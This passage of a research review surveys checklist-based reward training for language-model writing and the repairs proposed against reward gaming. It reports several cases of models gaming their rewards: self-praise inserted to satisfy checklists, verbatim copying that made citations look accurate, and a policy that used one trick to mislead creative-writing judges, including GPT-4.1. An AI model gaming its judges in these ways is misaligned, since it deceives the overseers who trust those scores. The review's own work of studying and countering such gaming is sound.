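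The preferences also appeared in base models without any fine-tuning. Given only "time is" to complete, Llama 3.1 produced metaphors ranging from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's reply might, 87% of its metaphors for time used a river. With the same opening, 85% of OLMo 3's metaphors for time and 76% of Qwen3's used a thief. All three models most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge.

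Fortier and colleagues conclude that later training reveals and amplifies sameness already present in the base model. The evidence is good for short metaphors on five topics, but a story leaves far more room for variation, and the fine-tuning experiments used only one model. The most common image also sometimes changed between stages, so later training has some influence over which image dominates. Dhingra cites a study that found the same plot elements recurring in model-written stories even when the wording differed, which suggests that the sameness isn't limited to metaphors.

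The two lighthouse stories from the Rubicon project fit this account. The keeper Elias and the storm appeared both before and after training, so the checklists neither introduced nor removed them.

The experiments by Fortier and colleagues don't show how much sameness checklist training adds, because their reinforcement learning didn't use checklists. The formula for expected reward gives a reason to expect some narrowing, as does Motwani and colleagues' finding that a model trained on pointwise scores lost more randomness in its word choice than one trained on comparisons. But randomness in word choice is only a rough guide, since a model can tell the same story in many different words.

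Adding a criterion against a particular habit probably wouldn't help for long. If the checklist penalised comparing time to a river, the penalty would push the policy towards its next most frequent metaphor, and it might then often compare time to a thief.

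## Which repairs reduce gaming, and by how much?

Besides penalising single habits, researchers have tried changing which criteria count, where the criteria come from, or how the judge reaches its verdicts. They tested most of these repairs on medical answers, scientific answers or instruction following, and usually used another model to measure the improvement.

### Scoring on a random part of the checklist

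A policy gains most from a shortcut when the same criterion rewards it at every step. If tidy headings always satisfy "is well organised", the policy will add them to everything. Yang and colleagues' method, Rubric Dropout, makes that reward unreliable by dropping a random 30–50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step and computing the share satisfied from the rest. The judge still assesses the whole list in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

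All the drafts for a prompt have to share the same subset of criteria, or their rewards would not be comparable. Suppose one step drops the lighthouse checklist's criteria on the ending, the motive and stock phrases. Five points remain, so drafts A and C score 1.0, B scores 0.8 and D scores 0.6. Training then discourages B for that step, even though B is the best draft on the full list. These errors should even out over many steps, because every criterion is equally likely to be dropped.

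The reliability of the signal is what changes. Suppose the software drops each criterion half the time. A draft that leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion loses the whole lead in half of the steps. If the lead comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, it disappears completely only once in 16 steps. Both drafts keep 2 points on average, but the first gets a much noisier signal. For a drop rate of f, the variance of a draft's lead is

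Var = f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and δ_k is how far the draft's verdict on it lies above or below the group's average. If each δ is roughly 1, the standard deviation is 2 points for the first draft and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows down single-criterion shortcuts more than broad improvement, though they call it an intuition and not an established mechanism.

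They trained models of three sizes with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger and much more expensive judge, scored the models' answers to prompts from outside the training data. These are its average scores over steps 400 to 600:

| Model size | Subject | Full checklist | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
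| 8 billion | Science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed each model's best score during training, but it slowed the decline afterwards. In science, the largest model lost 21.5 points from its peak with the full checklist and 16.4 with half the criteria dropped. Stopping at the peak would have worked better than either, since the model trained with the full checklist scored 67.5 at that point. Dropout therefore looks most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop, a problem that Mahmoud and colleagues' warning sign also addresses.

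Nearly all these figures are uncertain because they come from single runs. The researchers repeated only one setting, in which they trained the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine with half the criteria dropped. It scored 26.2 in the first run but 23.1 in the second, which is no better than with the full checklist.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria require the same thing, dropping each half the time removes that requirement in only one step out of eight, on average. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This added 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six settings. The largest gain again came in the repeated setting, where ordinary dropout had scored 1.1 points higher in the first pair of runs.

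The training checklists in these experiments had 27 to 30 criteria on average, so half a list still covered most of what mattered. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical results slightly worse than no dropout. Writing checklists often have only five to eight criteria, and a random half of the lighthouse list could easily contain nothing about the keeper. A developer would probably need a lower dropout rate or a longer list.

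### Adding criteria during training

Dropout can't penalise a fault that isn't on the checklist. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* adds criteria during training. For each prompt, the model o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, each with one response from the current policy and one from an earlier version. It lists differences that the checklist doesn't yet cover and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight new criteria to the original ones.

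The argument for this is that a list with fewer gaps points training in a better direction. If g_true is the update that a complete checklist would produce and g the actual one, then

‖g_true − g‖ ≤ S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to a change in its parameters. If a lighthouse checklist lacks criteria that readers would value at 5 points, adding 2 points' worth of them lowers the maximum error by two fifths. The proof assumes that the added criteria belong on the complete list and that the judge applies them correctly. It offers no protection against a new criterion that readers don't care about.

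The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 1,500 everyday prompts with human-written checklists, and tested it on AlpacaEval. The second column of results corrects for the benchmark's preference for long answers:

| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written checklists | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| The same, plus fixed general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% |
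| The same, plus criteria from single responses | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| The same, plus criteria from comparing with the initial policy | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| The same, plus criteria from comparing with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing responses produced better criteria than reading them one at a time. But correcting for length removed most of the apparent improvement, and the human-written checklists alone then showed no gain. The best online version beat the fixed requirements by only 1.2 points after correction. In a separate run on expert scientific prompts, adding online criteria raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2% to 38.1%. The experiments didn't measure gaming directly, although some of the new criteria, such as one against listing too many things, target it.

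In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) let the checklist change throughout training. Their 8-billion-parameter model searches the web and writes research reports with citations. Each prompt starts with a fixed set of criteria based on an initial search. At every step, another model reads the current reports and adds positive criteria for useful discoveries and negative ones for bad behaviour. For example, when reports copied passages word for word to make their citations look accurate, a negative criterion could penalise this.

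To stop the list from growing without limit, the software deletes added criteria on which every report gets the same score. Of the rest, it keeps those whose scores vary most.

Reinforcement learning raised the model's average on four tests of long reports from 53.9 to 65.6. The changing criteria account for only a small part of the gain. On three of the tests, the average was up to 2 points lower without them, although the gap was widening as training continued. The method doesn't need a stronger model to write the criteria. When Qwen3-8B, the policy's starting model, both wrote the criteria and judged, the gain after 1,000 steps was 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

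Deleting criteria that no longer distinguish between drafts is risky when a criterion penalizes an unwanted behavior. Once the policy stops praising itself, every draft passes the criterion against self-praise, so the software removes it. The policy could then relearn the habit and keep it until the criterion writer noticed it again.

Giving more weight to the criteria on which drafts differ most may also backfire. Yang and colleagues tested a method that does this, called POW3R. In medicine, the stronger judge's score was 27.0 with POW3R and 28.2 with the plain checklist. They suggest that when a model starts to game a criterion, only some of its drafts show it, so POW3R gives that criterion more weight and speeds up the gaming. The result comes from one run of a slightly modified version of POW3R. Yazdani and colleagues found a small benefit from a similar adjustment, but they measured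 it by the criteria met, a kind of score that gaming can raise.

For a story, the criterion writer would have no search results to draw on, only the differences between the drafts.

### Criteria that separate the best answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that a reward can be badly wrong about poor answers without doing much harm, as long as it ranks the best ones correctly. The reason lies in the formula from the previous section, in which training multiplies the probability of each draft by exp(r/β). Suppose that rewards and true quality are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. If q(u) is the true quality of a draft with reward u, the average quality after training is

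Q = ∫ q(u) e^(u/β) du / ∫ e^(u/β) du

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. With β at 0.1 and a perfectly accurate reward, Q is 0.90. If the reward ranks the worse half of the drafts in exactly the wrong order, Q is still 0.90 after rounding, because the trained policy almost never writes those drafts. If it reverses the better half, Q drops to 0.60.

The researchers therefore refined their checklists by comparing strong answers. The software scores answers with the current checklist and selects the top two. GPT-4.1 then explains what distinguishes them and adds or sharpens a criterion, and the cycle repeats. In one medical example, two excellent answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer must call for urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

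They trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with each version of the checklists and compared its answers on general prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, a more fully trained version of the same model. The model trained with checklists written from the prompt alone won 31.3% of comparisons. Refining the checklists on one pair of good answers raised this to 33.5%, one pair of excellent answers to 36.8%, and four pairs from a varied set of strong models to 39.7%. Training the model to imitate a strong model's answers gave 35.9%, so only the checklists refined on excellent answers did better than imitation. Over the same range of checklists, the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 0.300 to 0.351.

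In longer medical and financial runs, the policy trained on the most refined checklists maintained its quality for much longer than the others, but it eventually declined too. The refined criteria still had trouble with strong answers. On pairs of answers from Qwen3-8B, the initial checklists agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the refined ones 48–49%. Counting ties as errors makes these figures look worse than the 50% expected from guessing, but ties also give the policy nothing to learn from. The researchers deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the criteria and to judge the comparisons, which removed differences in taste. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would prefer the results.

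Choosing the top two stories by their scores on the current checklist is a weak point for fiction, because a strange and brilliant lighthouse story with a low score would never be compared. If the strong models also share a habit, such as a quiet ending, comparing their stories won't produce a criterion against it.

### Items against self-praise

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy based on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Its responses began to include claims that they satisfied all the requirements, so the researchers added two items to every checklist. One requires a clean response without artefacts such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete last sentence.

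A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every item on the list and 0 otherwise, so one line of self-praise reduced the reward to 0. He et al. report that the two items fully solved the problem, and that removing them brought back self-praise and overlong responses. They give examples but no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

He and colleagues also trained the judge. Human experts had checked responses against checklists item by item and explained each verdict. The judge first learned to imitate about 5,000 of these assessments, then trained by reinforcement learning on about 14,000 more prompts, with a reward for matching the experts. Its F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both false credits and missed ones, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's 0.723. They say the untrained judge was easier to game, but again give no figure.

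The complete method, which rewards a response only if it meets every criterion, raised the policy's score on the paper's benchmark from 51.4 to 58.1. When the reward was instead the share of criteria met, the score was 53.6. The benchmark also counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. Even so, rewarding the share of criteria met did better on one of the three kinds of task, instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4).

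Items like these should transfer easily to fiction, because no story needs to include praise for itself. But they cover only tricks that someone has already seen. All-or-nothing scoring is less suitable for fiction because it leaves many drafts tied at 0.

### Aligning the checklist with expert writing

Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports on a September 2026 post on Meta's research blog. The researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from a published, human-written computer science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Judging models then compared it with the original in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a checklist for each task, the replacement scored higher every time. The checklists tended to reward breadth and fluency,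 and to penalise experts for deliberate omissions.

Meta's repair is to revise the instructions for writing checklists until the resulting checklists score expert passages above the model's. The researchers then train the policy on these checklists and repeat the process with the improved policy's writing to find what the checklists still miss. In an early trial with 52 sections from 13 papers, expert passages initially scored 4.2 points below the model's on papers held back for validation. They first scored higher in the fourth round of revisions, and by the end they led by 2.76 points.

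The researchers then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and scored it on their own checklists, on a scale where human writing gets 10. After training, its paper sections scored 9.6 on the hardest of three checklists. Its score for stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, while the best commercial model tested scored 6.8. Its score for Wikipedia articles rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, well below GPT-5.6's 7.9. Meta attributes the weaker Wikipedia result partly to the limits of the Qwen model that acted as judge during training.

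Only 38 human judgments support the result. The researchers preferred the trained model's sections to the untrained model's 16 times to 2, but the sections came from their own papers, and an author may favour whatever resembles the original. Blind readers preferred the trained model's stories 19 times to 1, a margin unlikely to be luck even with so few judgments. Training therefore improved the stories, but the readers didn't compare them with stories from a model trained on ordinary checklists, so we don't know how much the expert alignment contributed.

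The method treats the expert passage as better by definition. Shen and colleagues instead treated GPT-4o's responses as better than a weaker model's in their filter. Meta's assumption seems safer for prose, but any criterion that separates human from machine writing can pass the test, whether or not it concerns quality. If published stories happen to contain fewer dashes, a criterion against dashes would help the expert passages score higher. The researchers acknowledge that their checklists may be biased towards their model.

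### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge can also be a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before giving a score. Liu and colleagues, whose policy learned to mislead judges of creative writing, tested whether reasoning judges are harder to game. They used a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, in place of human judges and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained policies on general requests, using the smaller judges' scores as the reward.

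Judges that gave a score without reasoning failed at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Most policies earned the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from the large model fell. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy didn't prevent it either.

Checklists didn't stop the policy from gaming the judge either. The large model wrote a checklist for each request, and the 14-billion-parameter judge used it during both its own training and the policy's. The checklists raised the trained judge's score from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large model.

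The large model's score kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges. But one of these was the policy that misled judges of creative writing, and it used the same trick in all of the roughly 100 responses the researchers inspected. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard, and on the large model, even after the researchers rewrote the large model's instructions to warn against it.

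Reasoning judges therefore closed the gap between the small judge and the large one, but both overrated the text. To close it, the small judges had to imitate the large model's written reasoning. Those that learned only from its scores were as easy to game as judges without reasoning. Longer reasoning also helped. Policies gamed judges that wrote about 40 tokens of reasoning more severely than those that wrote about 200, and policies trained with judges that wrote nearly 1,000 received the highest scores from the large model.

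A judge's agreement with the large model poorly predicted the outcome of training. The 14-billion-parameter judge with checklists scored 89.7 on agreement and the best reasoning judge scored 89.3, but training with them produced opposite outcomes.

Having the judge compare responses in pairs didn't help. Training took about six times as long, and the resulting policy scored 90.8% on Arena-Hard's creative writing section, again by misleading the judge. Comparison keeps the scores of all drafts from drifting towards full marks, as the Rubric Curriculum RL experiments showed for fiction, but a draft that misleads the judge can still win.

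These findings also weaken the evidence for the other repairs. Most of their gains were measured using a stronger model as the judge, and a policy that had learned to fool both weak and strong judges would also appear to succeed by that measure. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the responses, which takes little effort compared with the training.

Another approach is to train a judge on expert editors' changes to prose. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes a reward model trained this way. Its standard for good writing is largely the absence of faults, including clichés, needless ornament and an overly sweet tone, whereas most checklists reward what a text includes. Experts agreed with its choices between texts 66% of the time. The researchers used it to pick the best of several drafts, not to train a policy, so nobody knows how much a policy trained on its scores would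 learn to exploit its weaknesses.

### Which repair for which problem

The repairs deal with different problems, so a developer could combine several of them. The table includes three that earlier sections described:

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Text it was tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Random subsets of criteria | Stale checklist | Medical and scientific answers |
| Criteria from comparing current drafts | Missing criteria, stale checklist | General and scientific answers |
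| Checklists that change with the policy | Missing criteria, stale checklist | Research reports |
| Refinement on excellent answers | Missing criteria | General, medical and financial answers |
| Items against self-praise | Missing criteria | Instruction following |
| Judge trained on expert verdicts | Judge error | Instruction following |
| Alignment with expert writing | Missing or misguided criteria, stale checklist | Paper sections, Wikipedia articles, **stories** |
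| Judge that reasons first | Judge error, in part | General requests, including **creative writing** |
| Reward model trained on expert edits | Judge error | **Creative writing**, for choosing drafts only |
| Comparing drafts in pairs | Inflated scores | **Fiction**, medical answers |
| Checking suitable criteria by program | Judge error | Instruction following, questions about images |
| Stopping on the policy's own probabilities | Damage from long training | Medical and scientific answers |

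None of these repairs targets sameness, though Rubric Dropout reduced it slightly. The policy's word choice stayed more random late in training (an entropy of 0.347 against 0.295 in science), and its answers relied less on templates. Neither finding shows that Rubric Dropout would make plots more varied.

Human readers have assessed fiction from trained policies for only two of the repairs, pairwise comparison and alignment with expert writing. In both cases, they compared the trained model with its untrained version. Random subsets and changing checklists would cost little to try on stories because they need no new human labels. The main expense would be paying readers to judge the results, since a model judge could not settle whether the stories had improved.
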